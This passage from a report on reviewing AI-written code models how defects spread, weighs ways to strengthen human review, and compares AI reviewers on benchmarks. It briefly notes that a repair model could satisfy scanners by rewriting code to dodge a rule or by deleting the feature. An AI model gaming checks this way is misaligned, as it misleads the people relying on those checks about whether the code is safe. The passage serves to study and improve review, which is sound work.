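A flaw can also spread through a dependency, which is a package that a program loads instead of copying. One fix in the package can protect every program that uses it, but only after each program updates. A pasted copy receives no updates, and its owner may not know where it came from.

A project's own reviewers can affect these routes to very different degrees:

| Route | What the project's reviewer can stop |
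|---|---|
| Imitation within the project | The original flaw, and each later copy |
| The same flaw from the same model | Only the instance in their own project |
| Outgoing copies and dependencies | The original flaw, before a release or a copy carries it onward |
| Incoming copies and dependencies | The flawed code on arrival, if they inspect it |

Code that a project imports as a dependency is especially hard to review, because the pull request may show only the package's name and version number. Once a flawed release is public, its maintainers can publish a fix and a warning, but they can't remove the flaw from other people's copies.

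### Adding copies to the number of live defects

The formula for live defects in the previous section assumed that defects don't multiply. Now suppose that each month, agents and developers copy a fraction c of the live defects into new code in the same project, and that the copies reach the main code. With N live defects, the project gains r(1 − d) new ones and cN copies each month, and removes λN. The total stops changing when:

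N = r(1 − d) / (λ − c)

This works only if c is smaller than λ. Otherwise the project gains copies at least as fast as it removes defects, and the total keeps growing.

The earlier project had 100 new defects a month and a removal rate of 0.1. It settled at 400 live defects when reviewers caught 60% and at 700 when they caught 30%. If c is 0.05, those totals become 800 and 1,400. The average defect lasts ten months and produces half a copy in that time. Each copy produces another half, and so on, so each defect that escapes review leads to an average of two defects, including the original. Copying therefore doubles the effect of weaker review, from 300 extra live defects to 600.

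The effect could be larger, because reviewers also see the copies. If they catch copies as often as other defects, weaker review also raises c. Suppose agents and developers try to copy 12.5% of live defects each month. When reviewers catch 60% of the copies, c is 0.05, as before. When they catch 30%, c rises to 0.0875, and over many years the project would settle at 5,600 live defects instead of 1,400. One year after the catch rate fell, it would have about 1,470 live defects, compared with about 1,080 if c had stayed at 0.05.

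These results depend heavily on c, which nobody seems to have measured. It could be close to zero in a project where agents write mostly new kinds of code, and much higher in one with dozens of similar endpoints. It covers only copying within a project. A flaw that a model writes afresh counts as one of the r new defects.

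## Ways to strengthen human review

Telling reviewers to look for security flaws has better experimental support than any other way of strengthening human review. In one experiment, 72% of reviewers told to do this found at least one of two vulnerabilities, compared with 24% of the others. However, people wrote the code in that experiment, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether any measure helps independent reviewers catch more defects in AI-written changes.

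| Measure | What it changes | Evidence that reviewers miss fewer defects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth matched to risk | Where reviewers spend their time | Arithmetic and practitioners' opinions | Less time for other changes |
| Security instruction | What reviewers look for | Randomised experiment on human-written code | Possibly less attention to ordinary bugs |
| Smaller changes | How much reviewers must understand at once | Correlations in human-written code | Flaws that span several changes |
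| Independent reviewer | Who reads the code | Inconsistent correlations in human-written code | A second person's time |
| Evidence supplied with the change | What reviewers can check | Surveys about AI-written changes | More work for contributors |
| AI label | What reviewers know about the author | Experiments with mixed results, some on AI-written code | Little, but it relies on honesty |
| Volume limit | How many changes arrive | Arithmetic | Useful changes delayed or lost |

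### Matching depth to risk

Suppose a team has 40 hours to review 200 changes, and 20 of them affect network-facing components, which handle input from a network. One change in ten contains a defect, so there are two defects in the network-facing changes and 18 in the others. A reviewer who spends t minutes on a change catches its defect with probability 1 − e^(−t/30). The probability is 33% after 12 minutes, 50% after about 21 minutes and 86% after an hour, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

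The team can give every change 12 minutes. Or it can give each network-facing change an hour and divide the remaining 20 hours among the other 180:

| | Equal time | More time for network-facing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per network-facing change | 12 | 60 |
| Minutes per other change | 12 | 6.7 |
| Network-facing defects that escape | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Other defects that escape | 12.1 | 14.4 |
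| All defects that escape | 13.4 | 14.7 |

The second plan stops about 1.1 more network-facing defects but misses 2.3 more of the others, so it lets more defects through in total. It leads to less harm overall only if the average network-facing defect is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the average defect elsewhere.

If a network-facing defect is w times as harmful as any other defect, expected harm is lowest when reviewers spend 12 + 27 ln w minutes on each network-facing change and 12 − 3 ln w minutes on each other change, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hour in the example is about right when w is 6. When w is 10, the best split is 74 minutes for each network-facing change and 5 for each other change.

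The formula probably overstates the benefit of long reviews, because it implies that any reviewer will eventually find any defect. In experiments, many reviewers missed a flaw no matter how long they looked. If half the defects were of a kind these reviewers would never notice, the second plan would stop only about 0.5 more network-facing defects. The team might then gain more by changing who reviews the code or what reviewers look for.

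Sorting changes by risk can let more defects escape if the team misjudges the risk. Suppose the team mistakes five of the 20 network-facing changes for ordinary ones and spends their review hours on five harmless changes. If the two network-facing defects are spread evenly across the 20 changes, 0.6 escape, compared with 1.3 when every change gets equal time. But if both defects are in the five misjudged changes, 1.6 escape.

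That second case is plausible, because when a change's link to the network is hard to see, it is easy to misjudge the risk and to make mistakes in the code. In Anchorr, the flaw was in the code for a dropdown menu. A change that only switches on a feature flag can expose vulnerable code merged months earlier. A team that sorts changes by file name or by the agent's description would probably call both low-risk.

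The team can check its sorting by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen "low-risk" changes. In the example, three such reviews per batch of 200 changes would take an extra 2 hours and 40 minutes and find about one defect every four batches. Over time, the team would learn whether these defects are as harmless as it assumed.

Reviewers already say they treat some kinds of change more cautiously. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change that had passed its automatic tests without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

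| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring meant to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI-authored changes always came second and emphasised human explanation more, so the real differences are probably smaller than the reported ones. But caution about refactoring makes sense, because an agent that reorganises a web application can drop a permission check while every existing test still passes.

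These answers may make reviewers look more cautious than they are, since people tend to describe their own habits generously.

In a project cited by Rahman and colleagues, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners to design a layered, risk-based review process for AI-written changes to several files, then surveyed 43 people about the design. This work can show whether practitioners find the process sensible, but not whether they catch more defects with it.

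### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change for registering users of a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

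The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group got no special instruction. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Of those three, one also got a general checklist of 22 questions, and another got a checklist of seven questions chosen to fit this change. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

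| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 117 reviewers who received the instruction, 84 (72%) found at least one of the two flaws, compared with 8 of the 33 (24%) who did not receive it. The odds of finding a flaw were 84 to 33 with the instruction and 8 to 25 without it, a ratio of about eight. Reviewers with the instruction were about three times as likely to find a flaw, which is still a large effect.

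Neither checklist added a significant benefit. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the short checklist was close to a best case because the researchers wrote it knowing what the flaws were. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it, including one who considered the choice of MD5 and judged it a good one.

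An instruction can therefore direct reviewers' attention, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The results for review time fit this explanation. Reviewers who took longer were significantly more likely to find the logged password, a flaw they could work out from the code, but not significantly more likely to recognise MD5 as unsafe. In an earlier SQL injection experiment by some of the same researchers, longer reviews made no significant difference.

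The logged password is the more relevant flaw for AI-written code, because models did worst in LSCBench at tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. Only one of 33 reviewers noticed this kind of mistake without prompting. If the result carries over to AI-written code, the instruction would help most where models are weakest.

The instruction takes almost no effort to give, but reviewers who concentrate on security may miss more ordinary bugs. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. A standing reminder on every pull request might also lose its effect once reviewers get used to it. A team could avoid some of these problems by giving the instruction only for changes that handle outside input, passwords or permissions.

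### Smaller changes

Reviewers in the Chromium OS study missed more security defects when a change touched many directories, which suggests that teams should ask for smaller, more focused changes. This is only a correlation, though, and it comes from human-written code. Changes that touch many directories may also be harder in other ways, which splitting them wouldn't fix.

Splitting a change makes it easier to direct a reviewer's effort, though it doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, of which 100 handle input from the network. At 200 lines an hour, a security specialist would need five hours for the whole change. If the agent submits the 100 lines separately, the specialist can review them in half an hour and leave the rest to someone else.

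Some flaws may be visible only when a reviewer sees several parts of the code together. For example, one pull request might add a function that builds a database query, and another might add a vacation page that calls it. A team can make such flaws easier to catch by having the same person review related changes, or by asking contributors to link them and explain how they fit together.

Many reviewers already ask for smaller changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 51% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if it was very large and hadn't been split up. One respondent asked for staged pull requests because the effort of reviewing broad AI-generated refactoring "grows very quickly".

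### A reviewer who didn't direct the AI

Independent review can catch a misunderstanding that a developer has passed on to an agent. To require such review, a project has to count the developer who directed the agent as the author. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, explicitly treats the human contributor as the author, whatever tools they used.

The argument for independent review rests mostly on reasoning about shared mistakes, since nobody appears to have measured how many more defects it catches in AI-written code. Independent review also takes a second person's time, and a project with one active developer may have nobody to ask.

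A company can go further and require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. This makes sense if senior engineers know more about the system, but seniority is an imperfect guide to how well someone will review a change. Years of professional experience made no significant difference in the SQL injection experiment, while reviewers in the Chromium OS study did better on files they had often reviewed before. A junior developer who maintains the login system may review login code better than a senior engineer from another team.

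Requiring senior approval can also lead to the shallow review it is meant to prevent. If two senior engineers split 80 approvals a week and spend half an hour on each, reviewing takes each of them 20 hours. They will be tempted to approve some changes at a glance. A rule that sends only certain changes to the person who knows that code would take less time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 26 of the 171 respondents who proposed a team rule wanted something like this, such as a review by the responsible owner whenever an AI-authored change affects permissions or secrets.

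### Evidence supplied with the change

A contributor can save the reviewer work by explaining the change, testing it and showing the results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a contributor skips these steps. One respondent said it feels unfair if it "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Most respondents said they set conditions before they start reviewing an AI-authored change in detail. Two-thirds (66.5%) want its automated tests to pass first, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic description that seemed AI-written (64.9%).

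A fluent description used to suggest that the contributor understood the change, but an AI tool can now write one in seconds. Respondents put more weight on behaviour that is harder to fake. 82.4% said a professional response to the first feedback would strongly influence them when a newcomer submits AI-authored code, and 81.2% said the same of convincing test results. Only 23.4% said so of an active GitHub profile.

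A third of the respondents who proposed a team rule wanted evidence that fits the type of change. For a database change, that might be the database's plan for running the query and a note on how to undo the change. For the vacation page, it could be a test that logs in as one employee, requests a colleague's record and checks that the request is refused. The contributor could also show that the test fails without the permission check. A reviewer can confirm this in a few minutes, but might take much longer to find a missing check by reading the code, or might never find it.

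The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have turned this idea into a procedure. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, someone who uses an AI tool to find and fix a bug must have it take these steps:

1. Unless the bug is trivial, try to create a reproducer, which is a program or set of steps that makes the bug appear.
2. Stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
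3. Write a fix, build it, and check it with the reproducer or a complete new analysis.
4. Describe the problem and the solution.
5. State what was impossible, such as building or testing the fix.

The fifth step helps reviewers see where to look. If a contributor admits that they couldn't test the fix on the affected device, the reviewer knows that this test is the most important remaining check. The documentation also forbids the AI tool from sending anything itself, so a person has to look at the result before it reaches a maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the kernel.

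LLVM cites a pull request that included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. LLVM calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". The signal is strong because Alive2 checks the optimisation, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the contributor or the AI model.

AI-written explanations and tests are weaker evidence because they can repeat the mistake in the code. No study described here measured whether any of this evidence helps reviewers catch defects, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists that as a question for future research. Reviewers could become less careful if a long file of test results reassures them.

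The same survey suggests that supplying evidence affects how reviewers treat contributors. Of 128 respondents who discussed unequal effort, 57% said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly worked on the change. Some 45% said they were colder towards changes that seemed to come straight from a prompt, and mainly checked whether the code was safe to merge. That approach may catch just as many defects, but contributors probably learn less from it.

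### Labels and project rules

Contributors can label a change to show reviewers that an AI tool wrote some or all of it. Labeling takes almost no effort, but the experiments described earlier had conflicting results on whether it changes how people review.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that model names gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. The project shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Reviewers would still know from the shorter label to take extra care, as Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, had argued.

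By October, developers were ready to drop the line altogether. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) treats this as settled, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes it as a proposal. A later version of the kernel's page has no section on the label. According to the news site LWN, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but to do so in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches.

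Moving the AI label from the commit to the cover letter would still warn reviewers, but it would remove the warning from the project's history. LPAR, a critic of the change, points out that people who later find a defect will struggle to tell whether AI-generated code caused it. Researchers comparing AI-introduced with human-introduced defects would have the same problem. LLVM's labels are also intended to help reviewers, not to track which code is AI-generated, but contributors can put them in the commit message, which stays in the project's history.

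The two projects' rules are otherwise similar:

| | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The person who submits and signs off the change | The contributor, who always counts as the author |
| Before review | The submitter reviews all AI-generated code | The contributor reads and reviews all AI-generated code and text |
| Label | In the cover letter, under the October plan | Required if much of the content is AI-generated |
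| Agents acting alone | May not sign off changes or send bug reports | Banned, apart from one approved bot |

Both sets of rules mainly govern what contributors do before review and don't cover how long a reviewer should spend or what to check. LLVM adopted its policy because of a growing number of "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Under the policy, a maintainer who thinks a pull request isn't worth the effort of reviewing can ask for a justification and label the request "extractive".

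Similar rules are now common. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds (67.3%) require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. The Python library Requests instead tells contributors to remove lines that credit an AI tool and take ownership of every line themselves.

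Projects run by companies have comparable rules for public contributions. Contributors to Oracle's Graal are responsible for every change they submit, including the AI-assisted parts. PostHog, which makes analytics software, expects contributors to understand and test their code and be ready to explain it. Contributors to Meta's Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, need the team's approval before submitting a significant change. A company may have different rules for its own staff and private code.

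Contributors and reviewers may not follow a written rule, so its effect has to be judged by what they do. In the most relevant study, by Chen and colleagues, projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use, "richer review interaction" and differences in code quality, according to a summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The summary doesn't include the size of these effects or whether code quality was better or worse.

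This association is encouraging, but it doesn't show that policies make reviews deeper. A project may adopt a policy when AI-written changes start causing trouble, and reviewers may begin to comment more for the same reason. Some of the extra discussion could also be about the policy itself, such as requests to disclose which tool the contributor used. To learn whether policies reduce missed defects, researchers would need to compare how many defects escape review in similar projects with and without a policy.

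### Limits on incoming changes

A team that can't add review time can accept fewer changes. In the allocation example, if the team took only 100 of the 200 changes, with the same mix, and spent 24 minutes on each, about 4.5 defects would escape instead of 13.4. Halving the number of changes would by itself cut the total to 6.7, and the longer reviews would account for the rest of the reduction. The other 100 changes, including about 90 with no defect, would have to wait or never go in.

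Projects limit the volume of contributions in several ways. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they studied. Nearly half (91) let maintainers close pull requests with little or no review, 39 threatened to ban or block users, and 26 prohibited agents that act on their own. Only three capped the number of pull requests. Kilo Code, a coding tool, allows each contributor about three open pull requests at a time. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators.

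A stricter limit applies to the Linux kernel's staging area, which holds drivers that aren't yet good enough for the main kernel. In August 2026 the area's maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced that he would reject all AI-generated patches there except confirmed fixes for real vulnerabilities, according to the Russian-language news article *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026). He wanted to keep the area's simple tasks for beginners, who use them to learn how to contribute. For the same reason, LLVM forbids AI fixes for issues marked as suitable for newcomers.

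These two rules protect the supply of future reviewers, while a general limit can reduce it by turning beginners away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the growth in AI-generated contributions lowered the rate at which projects merged pull requests from one-time contributors by 18%. Some of the pull requests that were not merged as a result may have deserved rejection, but others probably came from people who would have gone on to help.

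Survey respondents preferred setting conditions to rejecting contributions outright. 55.6% said they would ask a newcomer to show that they understand a change before review if they suspected that the newcomer had submitted AI output and wouldn't stay to maintain it. Only 12.6% said they would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. Asking for an explanation takes a maintainer a minute or two, and it lets contributors who did the work prove that they did.

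## What automated checks and AI reviewers can take over

Automated checks already find many of the mistakes that a human reviewer would otherwise have to look for. One recent test used real changes to major open-source projects, containing vulnerabilities that the projects' own checks had missed. The leading AI reviewers found about three-quarters of these vulnerabilities. This is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer but a weaker reason to remove the human one, because an AI reviewer might miss some of the vulnerabilities that human reviewers catch, and the test included none of those.

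| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program and the results somebody expects | Pass or fail | Broken features | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Warnings about particular lines | Known dangerous patterns | Flawed logic and missing permission checks |
| AI review of a change | The changed lines, their description and the surrounding code | Written findings | Memory errors and many other flaws | Flaws spread over many files, unwritten rules |
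| AI audit of merged code | Some or all of a project's code | Written findings | Flaws that escaped review, including old ones | Unwritten rules |

### Tests and static analysis

Tests catch changes that break a feature, but most don't check security. In the benchmarks described earlier, more than half of the AI-written solutions that worked were still vulnerable. A project can add security tests, such as the one suggested earlier for the vacation page, and run them on every later change. If an agent drops the permission check, the test fails and blocks the merge, even if no reviewer notices.

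A project can also block a merge when static analysis produces a serious new warning. This helps most with flaws that a rule can describe, such as the use of a dangerous function. Reviewers in the Chromium OS study already caught all the flaws of that type, so a rule against dangerous functions may save reviewers time without catching many more flaws. The reviewers mostly missed access control and input validation flaws, which general rules often don't cover. A project can sometimes write its own rule for these, for example that every page must call the function that checks permissions.

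False alarms limit how strict such a gate can be. In the study of insecure file servers, the researchers' attack succeeded on only 39% of the flagged programs that ran. If a gate blocks too many harmless changes, developers may turn off the rule or rewrite safe code to avoid the warning.

### A pipeline that repairs code before review

Some systems also try to repair the flaws they find. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, describes one that works in five steps:

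1. A Claude model writes a Python program from a short request.
2. Two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit, scan the program. The same Claude model, in a separate role, also reviews it for vulnerabilities.
3. The pipeline adds background to the model's findings, including past vulnerabilities of the same type, known attack techniques and advice on writing safe Python.
4. The model rewrites the program using this material. In one version of the pipeline, it also receives the scanners' warnings.
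5. The same two scanners check the rewritten program.

Surikov ran each version ten times with four models on 26 requests covering nine types of weakness. The table gives the average number of scanner warnings per program:

| Model | First draft | Repaired without scanner warnings | Repaired with scanner warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
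| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Across the four models, warnings fell by 42% without the scanners' help and by 57% with it. But 15–22% of repairs, depending on the model and version, introduced a type of warning that the first draft didn't have, so repaired programs need another check.

Surikov gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Calculating them would require knowing which programs were really vulnerable, but the study measured security only by scanner warnings. Those warnings can't show whether a repair fixed a missing permission check or another flaw the scanners don't recognise.

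The 57% figure also partly reflects the design of the test, because the model saw the scanners' warnings before the same scanners graded its repairs. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could pass by rewriting a line to avoid a rule, or even by removing the feature. The results still suggest that such a pipeline can remove many familiar flaws before a person sees the code.

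### What AI reviewers find in real changes

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes to nine projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these changes, 258 had accidentally introduced a vulnerability that someone later found and fixed, and seven were attempted fixes that left a vulnerability in place. For most changes, the researchers confirmed the flaw by running an attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the fix.

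Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the actual cause. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the findings, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

| Model | All vulnerabilities found | Memory-safety flaws found | Logic errors found | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | $3.20 |
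| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | $3.33 |

The top four did not differ significantly. Yang and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's Fable models or GPT-6 Astra, so the best available reviewers may do better. All nine projects use C, C++ or Rust, so the results may not apply to web applications, where missing permission checks are more typical than memory errors.

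In 68% of the misses, the AI reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, caused the program to use memory it had already released. All eight models reported something in that file, but several described a memory leak or a logic error instead. A developer who investigated such a report might still find the real flaw, or might fix the wrong problem and merge the change.

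The results were less impressive on a company's private code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* describes two tests on real vulnerabilities at Airbnb. In the first, models reviewed the pull requests that had introduced 40 of the vulnerabilities. In the second, they audited merged code that still contained one of 49 known vulnerabilities.

| Model | Found in the pull request | Found in merged code |
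|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two columns. For pull requests, Airbnb told the models to report only new problems and to risk missing theoretical ones rather than raise false alarms. For audits, it told them to trace input through the code and check every entry point. The samples also differed. A single GPT-5.5 judge scored every model, including GPT-5.5.

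Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 pull requests and reported nothing on them. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new feature flag. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identified the faulty code but not the danger it posed. In one case it described code that bypassed a permission check as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use the bypass to perform a privileged operation for any user.

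All three models consistently missed some types of flaw, including errors in business rules and the exposure of fields that only staff should see. Models writing code for the LSCBench test also had trouble handling sensitive information, so AI reviewers may be worst at catching the kinds of flaws that AI authors are most likely to introduce.

### False alarms and comments that developers act on

AI reviewers also take up developers' time by reporting things that turn out not to matter. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same changes with the vulnerability repaired, and most models still reported something in more than half of them. Some of those findings may have been real problems, so the test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

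Suppose one change in 50 contains a vulnerability and a team has Opus 5.5 review 1,000 changes. At the rates in this test, the model would catch about 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities and produce about 2,200 findings. If a developer spent two minutes on each finding, the team would spend about five hours per vulnerability caught. The actual time is probably lower, because routine changes should draw fewer findings than changes to the security-sensitive code in this benchmark.

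A team can set the tool to report less, but it may then miss more. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities when it reviewed the changes directly and 47.5% inside OpenAI's Codex Security tool, which more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security review tool raised the share Opus 5.5 found from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes the tool finished, but it produced more than three times as many findings at about ten times the typical cost.

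Whether developers act on an AI comment depends partly on how specific it is. Duma and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues of more than 22,000 AI comments, in which those with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to changes. This finding doesn't show what share of all comments developers act on, or how many of the resulting changes improve the code.

Acting on an AI review can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewing model then read each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

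| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

The experiment measured correctness, not security, and a developer might have rejected some of the harmful edits. But it shows why tests should run again after a review.

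### Approval by Copilot

GitHub now lets an approval from its AI reviewer, Copilot, count towards the number a project requires before a merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature on September 1 as a public preview that is off by default. Administrators can switch it on for an organization or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organization decide. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

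If a project requires only one approval and turns this feature on, a change can therefore meet the requirement without human review. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Unless GitHub or the project prevents it, Copilot could both write a change and approve it.

A project could let Copilot approve changes to low-risk files and leave the rest to people. But the project might also consider small changes like those Opus 4.7 dismissed at Airbnb without opening a file to be low-risk, so a person should check a random sample of the changes that Copilot approves.

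According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, more than 12,000 organizations already run Copilot's review automatically on every pull request. Approval records will become a poorer measure of human review if more of those organizations also let Copilot approve changes.

### When checks share blind spots

Two checks that each miss 30% of vulnerabilities will together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same vulnerabilities, the second check catches nothing new, and together they still miss 30%.

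Most real pairs fall between these extremes. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if both checks always miss the same vulnerabilities. If each check misses 30% of vulnerabilities, the share that both miss is 9% + 21% × ρ.

The published counts from Yang and colleagues are enough to work out how much some pairs overlap:

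| Pair of reviewers | Missed by each | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 and 117 | 28 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, directly and in Codex Security | 117 and 139 | 61 | 108 |
| Opus 5.5, directly and in Anthropic's tool | 68 and 48 | 13 | 37 |
| Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol | 58 and 63 | 14 | At least 27 |

(The Opus row covers 260 changes and the others cover 265.)

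GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol tend to miss the same vulnerabilities (correlation of about 0.56). Two checks with that correlation that each miss 30% of vulnerabilities would together miss about 21%, compared with 9% if they were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol found only four vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Sol missed, so adding the older model as a second reviewer would help very little.

Models from different companies also miss many of the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 all missed the same 27, when only three or four would be expected if their misses were independent. All eight models missed 23, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Still, combining models from different companies was worthwhile, because Grok and GLM together found 36 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Sol missed.

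These overlaps may come from weaknesses the models share from their training. But some vulnerabilities may also be harder for any reviewer to find, or the judge may have been too strict about certain findings. Whatever the cause, a team choosing a second reviewer faces the same overlap.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. When both reviews came from the same model, they shared 52.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% when they came from different models.

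But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Only a third of the material was code, and Song couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews. In Xiang and colleagues' programming experiment, the reviewer's ability also seemed to matter more than whether it differed from the writer.

A model can often recognise its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a formal method had proved vulnerable, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. A separate security review by the same model is therefore better than none. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that flagged every sample would have scored 100%.

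*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family can't be independent checks because they share training data and other influences. It adds that without a separate statement of what the software should do, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. For the vacation page, a second model might find nothing wrong if no document or test specifies that employees may see only their own records.

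Some products now combine several AI reviews. GitHub introduced a Copilot tier on November 30 that combines what it calls independent AI reviewers, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several reviews raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed problems and false alarms, by up to 43.67%. However, separate reviews may still miss the same problems.

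People and AI reviewers probably also share some blind spots. The models in Yang and colleagues' test found 69.6% of vulnerabilities whose cause lay in one file, but only 38.5% of those that involved five or more files. Human reviewers in the Chromium OS study also missed more security defects in changes that touched many directories. So if a human and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of defects, both will probably miss the same defect more often than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

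### Audits of merged code

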